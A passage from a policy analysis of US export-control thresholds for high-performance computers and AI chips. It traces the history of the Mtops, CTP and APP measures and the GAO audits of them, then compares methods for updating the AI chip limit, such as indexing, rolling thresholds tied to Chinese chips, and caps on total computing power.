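The factor in brackets is 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit numbers and 1/2 for 16-bit numbers. Operations on shorter numbers therefore count for more than they do under TPP, where a 16-bit operation counts a quarter as much as a 64-bit one.

Suppose a processor has one floating-point unit and a clock that ticks 200 million times a second. On each tick, it can add one pair of 64-bit numbers or two pairs of 32-bit numbers. It scores 200 × 1 = 200 Mtops at 64 bits and 400 × 2/3 = 267 Mtops at 32 bits, and the higher figure counts. In 1994, exporters could ship computers of up to 260 Mtops to most countries without an individual licence, so this processor's 32-bit speed would have put it over the limit.

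For machines with many processors, the formula gave additional processors less weight than the first. If the processors had separate memories and fast links, the first counted in full, the 2nd to 32nd at 75%, the 33rd to 64th at 60%, and the 65th to 256th at 45%. A hundred processors of 100 Mtops each scored 5,965 Mtops instead of 10,000. But exporters did not add together the performance of processors that communicated over an ordinary local network, so the same hundred processors, in separate computers on an office network, scored 100 Mtops.

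### Adjusted peak performance

By 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that CTP ranked computers badly. Ordinary processors had gained circuits for sound and video that worked on short numbers, and counting those operations could overstate a machine's value for scientific work by up to a factor of two. The formula also did not distinguish cheap systems from vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers and were better at many military calculations.

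BIS replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP), which counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = sum over all processors of (weight × peak 64-bit speed)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. BIS chose these weights after comparing what share of peak speed each kind of machine achieved on relevant programs. Unlike TPP, APP therefore includes a rough allowance for utilisation. It is measured in weighted teraflops (WT), each equal to a trillion weighted FLOP/s.

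The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) calculates APP for real machines. Each processor in the Cray X1E, a vector supercomputer, performs 16 operations per clock cycle at 1.13 billion cycles per second, or about 0.018 trillion FLOP/s. Multiplying by 0.9, the weight for vector processors, gives 0.0163 weighted teraflops (WT), so a machine with 1,024 processors scores about 16.6 WT. The first APP limit was 0.75 WT, which 47 of these processors would exceed.

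The Cray XT3 used ordinary AMD processors that scored 0.00156 WT each. With 4,096 of them on Cray's own network, the machine scored 6.39 WT. If a buyer put the same number of similar processors into four-processor servers and connected the servers by Ethernet, the cluster would have the same peak speed but score 0.00624 WT, the score of a single server. APP thus kept CTP's exemption for ordinary networks.

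The guide also explains how to score a computer whose extra speed only the manufacturer or its agent can unlock, which BIS's notes on AI chips do not settle. The exporter scores the machine as shipped and recalculates after any upgrade. Spare processors that programs cannot use do not count toward the score.

### The limits and the wait for Congress

In 1996, the US government sorted countries into four tiers. The third contained about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and its limits caused most of the argument. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, recorded many of those limits in *Export Controls* (2000) and *Export Controls* (2002).

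BIS later raised the APP limit together with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls. Two BIS rules made these increases. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation, Removal of Foreign National Review Requirements* (2016) raised the limit from 8.0 to 12.5 WT, and *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018) raised it from 16 to 29 WT.

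| Date | Limit | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 Mtops | supercomputers |
| February 1994 | 1,500 Mtops | supercomputers |
| January 1996 | 2,000 Mtops | military buyers in the third tier |
| January 1996 | 7,000 Mtops | civilian buyers in the third tier |
| February 2000 | 20,000 Mtops | civilian buyers in the third tier |
| August 2000 | 28,000 Mtops | all buyers in the third tier |
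| January 2001 | 85,000 Mtops | all buyers in the third tier |
| January 2002 | 190,000 Mtops | all buyers in the third tier |
| April 2006 | 0.75 WT | computers |
| September 2016 | 12.5 WT (from 8.0) | computers |
| October 2018 | 29 WT (from 16) | computers |
| October 2022 | 4,800 bits × TOPS, later TPP | AI chips |

The limit for civilian buyers in the third tier rose 27-fold between 1996 and 2002, equivalent to doubling every 15 months. But it stayed at 7,000 Mtops for about three and a half years, and nearly all the growth came in the two and a half years after July 1999.

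Congress had slowed increases in November 1997. The defence authorisation act for 1998 required the President to send Congress a report justifying any new limit for the third tier, then wait before the limit took effect. The report had to cover foreign availability, all potential military uses at the new level, and their effect on national security. The act also required exporters to notify the Commerce Department of certain sales, which then needed a licence if another department objected within ten days.

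The waiting period kept the changes announced in August 2000 from taking full effect until the following fiscal year, according to *High Performance Computers* (2002), a Commerce Department report. The new notification level for sales took effect in February 2001, about six months after the announcement. By 2006, the required wait was 60 days.

International negotiation delayed updates further. The Wassenaar members agreed on new limits in December 2017, and BIS put them into effect in October 2018. Even then, BIS expected the 29 WT limit to become outdated quickly. It estimated that exporters would have to file 600 more licence applications annually without another increase the next year.

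### Setting a line between two bounds

The government set the 1996 limits after a review in which it tried to find a principled way to choose the number. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) calls the Stanford study by Goodman and colleagues a key element in that decision. They started from three conditions for a useful control: some important military problems need fast computers, some hostile or risky countries could use such computers to solve those problems, and governments can keep the machines from those countries.

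The last condition sets a lower bound, because a limit is pointless if it is below the speed of machines that governments cannot control or that the restricted countries already have. Whether officials can control a machine depends partly on its size, how many the manufacturer sells, how many dealers sell it, and whether buyers can expand it later. The team put this bound at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and more than 16,000 before the end of the decade.

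To find the upper bound, they asked engineers and military users for the smallest computer that could do each important job in a useful time, and looked up its CTP. One group of research and design tasks needed at least about 7,000 Mtops. A group of military operations, including detailed weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, needed at least about 10,000. A limit above 7,000 would therefore release the computers needed for some of the research and design tasks.

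In 1995, officials could set the threshold anywhere between about 5,000 and 7,000. A cautious government would set it near the bottom to control as much as it could. A government that cared only about the listed uses would set it just under 7,000, which would reduce restrictions on exporters without weakening security. The government set its limit for civilian buyers at 7,000, the top of the range.

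The range does not last, because its lower bound rises as mass-market computers get faster, while its upper bound, the computing power needed for a given task, tends to fall as programmers improve their methods. The team forecast that the lower bound would pass 7,000 Mtops by 1997 and 10,000 in about 1998.

After the bounds cross, no threshold works for those tasks, because any limit low enough to cover the necessary computers also covers machines that smugglers and ordinary dealers can easily supply, so it can't be enforced. The government can then raise the threshold to protect more demanding tasks, if there are any, or stop controlling hardware for that purpose. New military uses can create a workable range again, but faster computers can do so only if someone needs them for something important.

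Stanford's Center for International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) repeated the exercise three years later in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, which found that export controls were still viable but much weaker. High-performance computers had many military uses, but few were all three of extremely important, likely to interest a restricted country, and impossible without a computer whose export could be controlled.

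The method's great advantage is that outsiders can check and debate each bound. Its weak point is the upper bound, because setting it requires information that only military users have. Goodman and colleagues had about three months for their study and called the data on military uses inadequate. They also warned that CTP did not measure some capabilities those users needed, such as fast communication between computers.

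### What the auditors found

Later governments kept updating the lower bound but largely neglected the upper one. In August 2000, officials expected an eight-processor computer of 26,000 Mtops to be widely available within months, so they raised the limit from 20,000 to 28,000 Mtops. The law required them to consider all military uses up to the new limit. GAO counted 172 such uses in a study sponsored by the Defense and Commerce Departments, but the President's report covered only 22. Forty-seven of the 172 ran on computers between the old and new limits.

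The report also did not assess how any of these uses would affect national security. It said that most of the countries concerned had little ability to use fast computers for military purposes, but it based this claim on a study whose authors said they lacked the information to judge.

GAO also called the whole system ineffective because buyers could link uncontrolled computers together. Engineers had already built clusters of up to 70,000 Mtops from readily available parts, two and a half times the new limit. The objection was serious, but clusters were not perfect substitutes for supercomputers. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because staff had to manually do much of the scheduling and data handling that a supercomputer's software did automatically.

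The auditors made similar complaints about the next two increases. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found that the January 2001 changes lacked adequate justification. The government based the 2002 increase to 190,000 Mtops on a forecast that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would soon be common. In *GAO: Tighten U.S. supercomputer export restrictions*, IT World Canada reported that only one of the ten companies GAO surveyed had such a server. Industry forecasts let officials raise a limit before it becomes obsolete, but the companies that supply the forecasts profit from a higher limit.

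GAO wanted a panel of experts to look for alternatives to Mtops. The Commerce and Defense Departments replied that they were already studying the matter, but gave GAO no evidence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the options proposed since 1999 ranged from counting processors to including memory and interconnect bandwidth. All of them raised problems of definition or required more confidential data from manufacturers. The APP formula of 2006 was easier to calculate, but it did not address clusters on ordinary networks. BIS instead cited Chinese clusters among the world's fastest computers as a reason for setting the limit as high as 0.75 WT.

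### Why a 64-bit measure misses AI chips

APP suited the scientific supercomputers of 2006, but 64-bit circuits have since become a lower priority in Nvidia's data-centre chips, as Del Sozzo and colleagues found. With the weight of 0.3 for non-vector processors, three of those chips score as follows:

| Chip | 64-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | APP (WT) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 19.5 | 5.9 | 4,992 |
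| B200 | 37 | 11.1 | 36,000 |
| B300 | 1.2 | 0.36 | 54,000 |

From the A100 to the B300, TPP rises almost elevenfold while APP falls by 94%. One B300 scores less than half the 2006 APP limit, and 72 of them linked together would score about 26 WT, still below the 2018 limit. A chip with no 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero.

The newer chips can also do more for science than their lower APP suggests, because software can imitate 64-bit arithmetic on circuits for shorter numbers. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits. A program can cut these into eight slices of at most seven bits, which fit into 8-bit whole numbers. It then multiplies two numbers slice by slice, as in long multiplication, and adds the results in the right positions. This takes 64 short multiplications, or 36 if the program leaves out products too small to matter.

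The B200 performs 4,500 trillion INT8 operations per second. Dividing by 36 gives 125 trillion imitated 64-bit operations per second, more than three times the speed of its FP64 circuits. The B300's INT8 circuits are much slower, at 154 trillion operations per second, but the same calculation gives 4.3 trillion, again more than three times its FP64 speed. These are upper limits, since the program also needs time to split the numbers into slices and reassemble the results, and it may need more slices if the numbers in a matrix differ greatly in size. The method works best for large matrix multiplications, in which the program can use each slice many times.

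It's unclear whether 64-bit arithmetic emulated in software counts towards Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) guide tells exporters to use the rate at which the programmer sees results, and lets them express an operation that takes several clock cycles as a fraction per cycle. On that reading, emulation would count, and the B300 could score up to 1.3 weighted teraflops (WT) instead of 0.36. But almost any processor can emulate 64-bit arithmetic given enough time, so the guide's rule that some chips score zero makes sense only if BIS counts hardware alone.

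### How quickly a fixed number goes out of date

Different kinds of performance grow at different rates, so the choice of measure also affects how often a limit needs changing. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate how long each took to double in Nvidia's data-centre chips between the mid-2000s and 2025. If a rate continues, the time until hardware improves by a factor k is:

years = doubling time × log2 k

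Here log2 k is the number of doublings in k, such as 2 for a fourfold improvement and about 3.3 for a tenfold one.

| Measure | Doubling time (years) | Years to grow fourfold | Years to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 1.43 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| FP32 speed | 1.67 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| FP64 speed | 2.05–3.79 | 4.1–7.6 | 6.8–12.6 |
| Memory size and bandwidth | 3.29–3.41 | 6.6–6.8 | 10.9–11.3 |

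The APP limit rose from 0.75 to 29 WT in twelve and a half years, doubling about every 2.4 years. This is within the range of doubling times for FP64 speed, so regulators roughly kept up with the type of arithmetic they measured. BIS has not raised the AI chip threshold in line with chip speed. If it had raised the threshold from 4,800 at the rate of FP16 speed starting in October 2022, it would have reached about 33,000 four years later, just below the score of a B200. That would have suited a rule meant to single out the newest chips, but it would have removed controls on chips several times as fast as the A100.

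The formula can also convert a performance gap into a delay in years. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the best Nvidia chip had 23.6 times the performance of the best one available to China without a licence, and that the 2026 policy changes could reduce this ratio to 3.54. If export scores grow as fast as FP16 speed, the first gap equals about six and a half years of progress and the second about two years and seven months.

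At the same rate, hardware improves by only 8% during a 60-day wait for Congress and by 27% during a six-month wait. In three and a half years, which is how long the government left a threshold unchanged after 1996, hardware becomes more than five times as fast. Infrequent reviews therefore put thresholds much further behind hardware than the notice period does. Goodman and colleagues recommended a review at least every twelve months, and an appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already suggested indexing the limits to technical progress.

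### Ordinary products above the line

A fixed limit becomes a political problem when hardware improves so much that the limit begins to cover products many people buy. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee asked him to lift the controls because the company's workstations had begun to exceed them. The supercomputer limit was still 195 Mtops, and the government raised it the following year.

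In 1999, Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, exceeded the 2,000 Mtops limit above which military buyers in the third tier needed a licence. Its multimedia circuits could perform four 32-bit multiplications and four additions on each clock tick. At 450 million ticks per second, this comes to 3,600 million operations per second, or 2,400 Mtops after adjusting for word length and before any discount for combining units. Apple used the restriction in its advertising, promoting the G4 as a supercomputer.

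Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, with a TPP of 5,280, is a similar case under the AI chip rule. By the Stanford method, this suggests that the lower bound may have reached 4,800, since officials can hardly track every gaming card. But Nvidia alone designs these cards, and it responded to the rule by making a slower version for China. A company that complies can keep a mass-market product out of official sales channels, even if the government cannot stop travellers and small dealers from carrying it across borders.

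Server CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run most software in data centres, are now crossing the lower limits too. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined more than 900 AI chip products and found 13 Intel Xeon CPUs that may require notice to BIS before export to China. Tesla's D1 chip and three CPUs from the company Tachyum may need a full licence. Designers have been adding circuits for matrix multiplication to CPUs so that customers can run AI models without a separate AI chip.

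CPU datasheets rarely list TOPS, so the exporter has to calculate it from the number of cores, the operations per clock cycle and the clock speed. As with AI chips, the choice of clock speed can determine whether the rule applies, and CSET wants BIS to specify whether to use the base or boost clock.

CSET thinks BIS probably did not intend to cover CPUs, because BIS's list of AI chips omits them. If the rule continues to apply to CPUs, Intel and AMD could disable the matrix circuits in those made for China. Intel has already disabled a vector feature on its 2021 Alder Lake processors, first through built-in software and later by physically altering the chips. Exempting CPUs would avoid that expense, but it would also let Chinese companies run more models on CPUs and save their scarce AI chips for training.

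## Ways to set and update the number

Whether a threshold should rise, stay the same or fall over time depends on what it is for. The US limit of 4,800 TPP could serve at least three purposes, and by December 2026 each would require a very different number.

One possible goal is to keep American developers a constant distance ahead of Chinese ones. The limit can then rise with the best chips. FP16 speed in Nvidia's data-centre chips doubles about every 1.43 years. At that rate, the October 2022 limit of 4,800 would rise to about 36,000 by late 2026.

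A government might instead want to keep a particular capability out of reach, such as training a model that helps people design weapons. That limit has to fall as algorithms improve. If they halve the necessary computation every nine months, a developer in December 2026 needs only about a forty-seventh as much as in October 2022. To offset this, BIS would have had to cut its chip limit to about 100 TPP. Many new laptops contain a processor that performs around 50 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 400 TPP, so a chip threshold can't keep the capability out of reach for long without covering ordinary laptops. A cluster limit could last longer, but it would also have to fall quickly. At the same rate, the 12 million TPP that BIS set for remote access in November 2026 would have to drop to about 4.8 million within a year.

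To avoid affecting ordinary buyers, either the limit has to stay above the performance of the fastest gaming cards, or the law has to exempt those cards. An exemption is better because regulators can then set the limit without having to account for gaming cards.

Regulators and legislators have used or proposed several ways of moving the number:

| Method | What moves the number | Who controls that | How fast it moves |
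|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | a new rule or statute | BIS or Congress | in a day or over several years |
| Peg to an American product | a product launch | the chipmaker | at each launch |
| Written schedule | the calendar | the agency, in advance | every quarter, in the US example |
| Index | growth in chip speed | whoever picks the growth rate | continuously or yearly |
| Rolling threshold | China's best chip | intelligence agencies and BIS | yearly |
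| Share of domestic sales | sales to American customers | the chipmaker and its customers | continuously |
| Delegated review | a finding that technology has changed | the European Commission | over some months |

### A fixed number

Most thresholds stay fixed until an agency or a legislature changes them. BIS can change one in a day, as it did in November 2026, but the process can also take much longer. The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and according to GAO, companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would replace the rule. BIS sent a replacement for White House review the following February and withdrew it about two weeks later, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports. BIS did not formally remove most of the old rule until November 2026, 18 months after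 the announcement.

During those 18 months, the rule was still in the regulations but the government did not enforce it. The law firm Pillsbury explains that GAO considered the decision not to enforce it to be itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress but had not. Morrison Foerster adds that it was unclear whether parts of the original rule that restated older guidance still applied. Exporters could not be sure of the number's legal force.

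Congress may write the numbers into a statute. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a bill introduced in April, defines two groups of data-centre chips. "Covered" chips would need a licence for export to China and other countries of concern. They include every chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and any chip that meets the memory and link limits Intel described to its customers in 2025.

"Restricted" chips have a TPP of at least 21,000, or a performance density of at least 21 and a TPP of at least 1,600. A chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 is also restricted if its TPP is 4,800 or more, or if it exceeds certain lower limits on TPP and density together. In the House, Mast's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding nearly the same text to the annual defence bill. The amendment would require BIS to refuse every licence to export a restricted chip to these countries.

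Under these definitions, the H200 is covered but not restricted, since it has a TPP of about 15,800 and a density of 19.4. Half a B200 would have a TPP of only 18,000 but would be restricted as a new product. New chips therefore face a limit less than a quarter as high as the one for older chips. This prevents chipmakers from designing a new chip to fall just below 21,000, as Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below earlier limits.

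The bill also makes the limits easier to tighten than to relax. "Covered" includes anything that BIS lists in entry 3A090, so BIS could widen the definition at once by amending that entry. To change the numbers in the statute, BIS would have to wait until 24 months after the Commerce Department gives Congress a national AI strategy. It would then need to find that the change does not harm national security, consult two congressional committees at least 30 days ahead, and win a majority vote of the interagency committee on export policy.

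FP16 speed grows 2.6-fold in 24 months at the rate above. An earlier bill, summarised in congress.wiki's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), would have made BIS wait 36 months before adding technical parameters, enough time for FP16 speed to grow 4.3-fold. Neither bill indexes its limits to anything.

The AI OVERWATCH Act removes two causes of pressure to raise the threshold. It exempts chips not designed or marketed for data centres, so gaming cards can get faster without triggering the Act's controls. It also exempts server CPUs, which had begun to exceed BIS's lower limits. The Act's December 2025 text had only the first exemption.

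In December 2026, the House included the act in its final version of the defence bill, which Congress was on course to pass within days. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) describes the act's aim as blocking sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months.

### Pegs to American products

Officials can also define the limit relative to a chip that American companies already sell. In an August letter for the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), its chairman, John Moolenaar, mentions the ideas of selling China the fourth-best American chip or one with half the performance of the best.

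Both are easy to calculate from public datasheets, and both can jump when a new product comes out. Half the TPP of a B300 is 27,000, and half that of its successor, Rubin, is 70,000. A single launch would therefore raise the limit 2.6-fold, and the B300 would fall below it.

A ranking is even easier to manipulate. If officials rank Nvidia's chips by TPP and count each generation's main versions, Rubin comes first, followed by the B300, the B200 and the H200. A slightly faster version of Rubin would move the B200 down to fourth place and more than double the limit, even though American customers would gain almost nothing.

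Moolenaar's main objection to these pegs to American products is that they measure the wrong gap, because a chip that is several generations old in the United States may still be far better than anything a Chinese company can buy at home. This is convincing if the aim is to limit China's capabilities, but such a peg works directly if the aim is only to preserve a ratio between the two countries' best chips.

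Pegging the threshold to one named chip avoids the jumps, because that chip's specifications don't change. BIS seems to have set the original threshold of 4,800 this way, using the A100, but a fixed threshold goes out of date.

### A schedule written in advance

The AI Diffusion Rule contained the most detailed schedule so far. It applied to the total computing power that one approved company could install in one country, rather than to the speed of a chip. BIS set a separate figure for each quarter of 2025 and 2026 and one for all of 2027. These are some of them:

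| Period | Limit (million TPP) | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

Every figure in the schedule is a multiple of 15,825, which is almost exactly the score of an H100. BIS evidently planned the schedule in H100s, adding the equivalent of 20,000 per quarter at first and 50,000 per quarter from spring 2026. The limit grew eightfold in two years, doubling every eight months.

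BIS wanted the limits to stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. The early figures fit this aim fairly well. xAI's site in Memphis had 100,000 H100s in July 2024, about 15 months before the schedule allowed that many. By July 2025, the site had more than 200,000 AI chips, according to another letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP. The schedule would have allowed 220,000 H100s from July 2026.

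A schedule of limits in TPP also needs no amendment when chips get faster, because the same limit allows fewer of them. The limit for the end of 2026 would have allowed 270,000 H100s, about 119,000 B200s, or about 31,000 Rubin chips.

A schedule's weakness is that it depends on a forecast of how fast the largest clusters will grow. The gap between the limit and those clusters widens if they grow faster than the schedule and closes if they grow more slowly. BIS therefore stopped at 2027 and planned to review later limits each year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense. It said the three-year plan would give industry predictability, but the government abandoned the rule two days before most companies had to comply. Publishing future limits helps companies plan only if they expect the next administration to keep those limits.

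Other limits in the same rule did not rise. Sales to companies without special approval were limited to 790 million TPP per country for the whole period to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Governments that promised to protect the chips could get up to twice as much. BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) let a single buyer receive 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without an individual licence. BIS (2025) also set up a public page to show how much of each country's allowance it had licensed. The tally helps buyers plan, but it may also make them rush to order when an allowance is running out.

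### Indexing to hardware growth

An index replaces the forecast with a formula. If BIS had indexed the limit of 4,800 to FP16 speed from October 2022, it would be:

limit = 4,800 × 2^(years since October 2022 ÷ 1.43)

By December 2026, after 4.17 years, the formula gives a limit of about 36,200. The H200 would no longer be covered, since the limit would have passed its score in early 2025. The B300, which scores 54,000, would stay covered until about October 2027.

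The B200 scores 36,000, and the limit reaches that number after 4.16 years, so the chip would stop being covered in December 2026. Small changes in the assumptions determine whether it is still covered at that date. The limit would be only about 32,900 with a doubling time of 1.5 years, which keeps the B200 covered, but about 37,800 with a doubling time of 1.4 years, which does not.

Larger disagreements would arise over which measure to index the limit to. Memory bandwidth has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed, and a limit that grew at the same rate as bandwidth would be only about 11,000. FP16 speed is also an imperfect guide to the growth of TPP. From the A100 to Rubin, FP16 speed rises about 13-fold while TPP rises 28-fold, because designers put more effort into shorter number formats.

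The result also depends on the starting date. BIS published the limit in 2022 but apparently based it on a chip released in 2020. Counting from mid-2020 gives a limit of more than 110,000, which would exempt every Nvidia chip released before Rubin.

Updating the limit once a year, on a fixed date, would make it easier to follow. The limit would be about 23,000 throughout 2026 and rise to about 37,000 in January 2027. Exporters would know months ahead that the limit was about to rise above the B200, and BIS would have time to object. But with automatic increases, officials would have to act to stop a dangerous release, whereas a fixed number leaves the burden on those who want to relax the rule.

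### A line that follows China's best chip

Moolenaar's alternative is to measure the limit from China's own production. In July 2025, he asked the Commerce Department for a "floating technical benchmark" slightly above current Chinese chips. His August letter developed this into a "rolling technical threshold" covering TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. For each of these:

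limit = score of the best chip that China produces at commercial scale × (1 + margin)

The intelligence agencies would assess Chinese chips once a year, and BIS would use any assessment in which the agencies had at least medium confidence. Moolenaar argues that American companies could then keep Chinese customers dependent on American hardware without giving them much more computing power than they could get from Chinese suppliers.

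He doesn't give a number for the margin, which he describes only as "marginal". Suppose it is 10%. Huawei's leading chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C, which performs about 752 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and has a memory bandwidth of 3,200 gigabytes per second. Its TPP is therefore about 12,000, and the limits would be about 13,200 for TPP and 3,520 for memory bandwidth. The following table applies only these two limits:

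| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Fixed limit of 4,800 TPP | Rolling limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | below | above, because of its memory |
| A100 | 4,992 | about 2,000 | above | below |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | above | above |
| B200 | 36,000 | about 8,000 | above | above |

The rolling limits would allow the A100 but restrict the H20, whose fast memory was Moolenaar's main concern in July. They are also stricter than the January 2026 rule, under which BIS considers applications for the H200 case by case. The H200 would fall within both rolling limits only with a margin as large as 50%.

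#### Which Chinese chip counts?

The most serious objection is that the limit depends on a disputed estimate. In August 2025, Moolenaar described the 910C as China's leading chip in both quality and quantity. In December, he argued in another letter for the House Select Committee on the CCP that it was not really Chinese. The analysis firm TechInsights had found that its critical components came from factories in Taiwan and South Korea, and Moolenaar doubted that China could make the chip at scale without them.

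If the 910C doesn't count, the limit could fall from 13,200 to 8,800. Huawei announced the Ascend 950 for 2026 with about 1,000 trillion operations per second at FP8 and twice that at FP4. That gives a TPP of 8,000 in either format, and a 10% margin would bring the limit to 8,800. The same letter describes another planned Huawei chip, the 910D, as a step backward from the 910C, so newer Chinese chips aren't necessarily faster.

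White House officials reached a very different view of Huawei when they considered whether to allow H200 sales. According to a Bloomberg report that Moolenaar quotes, they found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system. Moolenaar replies that Huawei needed more than five times as many chips. Both statements can be true, since the officials compared whole systems and Moolenaar compared the number of chips in them. A threshold for chips should use the performance of one chip, but officials who care about what Chinese developers can build have good reason to look at the whole system.

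Better information would narrow these disagreements. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would require an official assessment of chips from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, covering their memory, links, die size, manufacturing yield and speed at each relevant precision. Mast's text also calls for an assessment of Chinese production in fiscal years 2026 and 2027, but doesn't use the result to set the limit.

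Exporters would not need to see the intelligence, because BIS could publish the resulting numbers once a year. They would still have to plan products around a limit that could fall. Chips usually take years to develop, so Nvidia might design one for a limit of 13,200 that has dropped to 8,800 by the time the chip is ready. BIS could reduce this risk by lowering the limit only after two assessments in a row support a reduction.

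China could also influence the American limit. Huawei might produce a very fast chip in small numbers to raise the limit and gain access to better American chips, which is why Moolenaar counts only chips made at commercial scale. But if Beijing wants developers to buy Chinese chips, it has a reason to hide progress and keep the limit low.

### Limits on total computing power

Because a chip limit doesn't restrict quantity, Moolenaar combines his threshold with a cap on China's total computing power, at 10% of the American total. The cap includes Chinese-made chips, so the amount left for American exports is:

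permitted exports = 10% of US computing power − computing power from Chinese chips

This subtraction makes the cap very sensitive to error. Moolenaar's August letter puts American deployment in 2025 at around 14 million AI chips and Huawei's output at no more than 200,000. As a rough example, suppose each American chip equals one H100. Ten percent of the American total is then 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's chips account for about 150,000 of those, leaving room for about 1.25 million.

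The Bloomberg report cites estimates that Huawei's capacity for the 910C would reach "a few million" in 2026. If American deployment stayed the same, two million of these chips would equal about 1.5 million H100s, and no exports would be permitted. A 20% error in the estimated speed of Huawei's best chip changes the rolling threshold by only 20%, but a disagreement over Huawei's output can change permitted exports from more than a million chips to zero.

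The American total is also uncertain. Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide over all years, so the US figure of 14 million for a single year probably includes many weaker chips. If the average chip among those 14 million is half as powerful as an H100, the room for exports falls from 1.25 million to about 550,000.

A cap on a country's total computing power also has to account for chips already there. According to the December letter, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, so a cap of 10% of the American total would be about 7.5% of the world total. If China already has more than that, BIS would have to refuse all sales until American capacity grows enough to raise the cap above China's total.

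The AI Diffusion Rule put similar caps on companies, whose computing power is easier to measure because a company knows what it owns. An approved company from a group of close allies could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside that group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Because these limits were percentages, they would have grown automatically with each company.

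#### Half of American shipments

The January 2026 rule caps each product's exports to China at half of its American shipments. The rule measures both amounts in TPP, but they are for the same chip, so its TPP score cancels out. The rule therefore allows up to one chip to be exported to China for every two shipped in the United States, and number formats, rounding and the exact formula for TPP don't affect the cap.

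This limit needs no intelligence estimate. The allowance never falls because it counts all shipments since a product's launch. It may be largest when American customers have moved to the next generation and Nvidia has old chips to sell.

The manufacturer can also influence the result by discounting an old chip at home to create room for exports, or by selling several versions under one product name. BIS (2026) partly protects American buyers by also requiring that the exports not take factory capacity away from similar or more advanced chips for customers in the United States. This is difficult to verify because the same factories serve many companies, and a chipmaker can often claim that it would not have used the capacity otherwise.

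### Delegated review

The EU can move its threshold up or down. Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the European Commission amend the threshold of 10^25 FLOP to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a form of secondary law, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council, where the member states' governments meet, objects within three months. They can extend this period by another three months.

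This is slower than a BIS rule that applies on publication but much faster than amending the Act. The Commission can also consider evidence that no formula includes, such as a new training method that suddenly makes small models more capable.

Because the Commission has discretion, developers can't predict whether the threshold will rise or fall. The article's two reasons for changing it can also conflict. More efficient algorithms make a given amount of computation more dangerous, which favors a lower threshold, while cheaper hardware puts more companies above a fixed threshold and may tempt the Commission to raise it. The Act should have specified which consideration comes first. It also sets no deadline for each review, so a busy Commission can leave an outdated number in place. Requiring the Commission to publish a decision every year, even a decision to change nothing, would address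 this.

### Stockpiling and lobbying

Buyers who expect a limit to fall have a reason to order early. A rising limit has the opposite effect, since buyers may delay their orders if they expect a better chip to become available next year.

Regulators can prevent a rush by announcing a stricter limit on the day it takes effect, but this hurts companies that have already made chips for the old one. The AI OVERWATCH Act would go further by cancelling existing licences for covered chips on enactment. Until 14 days after Congress receives the AI strategy, BIS would also have to refuse new applications within one business day. For later changes, however, the required consultation with committees would give at least 30 days' notice. If the plan leaked, a company could use that time to ship chips that the change would cover.

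The method also affects whom lobbyists target. They can press BIS at every revision of a number fixed in regulations, but have to press Congress if the number is in a statute. The Business Times reports that Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that removed the GAIN AI Act from the 2025 defence bill. A year later, lawmakers backed the AI OVERWATCH Act after questioning Nvidia's chief executive about the diversion of chips to China. The limits in the new bill had been public for months, so the timing owed more to politics than to any change in hardware.

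With a rolling threshold, lobbyists would try to influence the estimate used to set it. American chipmakers would gain from a high estimate of Huawei's chips, because it would raise the limit on their own. Moolenaar accuses Huawei of overselling the 910C as well, but in the headline of the Reuters article he cites, Huawei's chief executive complains that the United States exaggerates the company's achievements. Officials should therefore rely on tests of actual chips where possible, rather than on what either side says about Huawei.

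### Changing the metric

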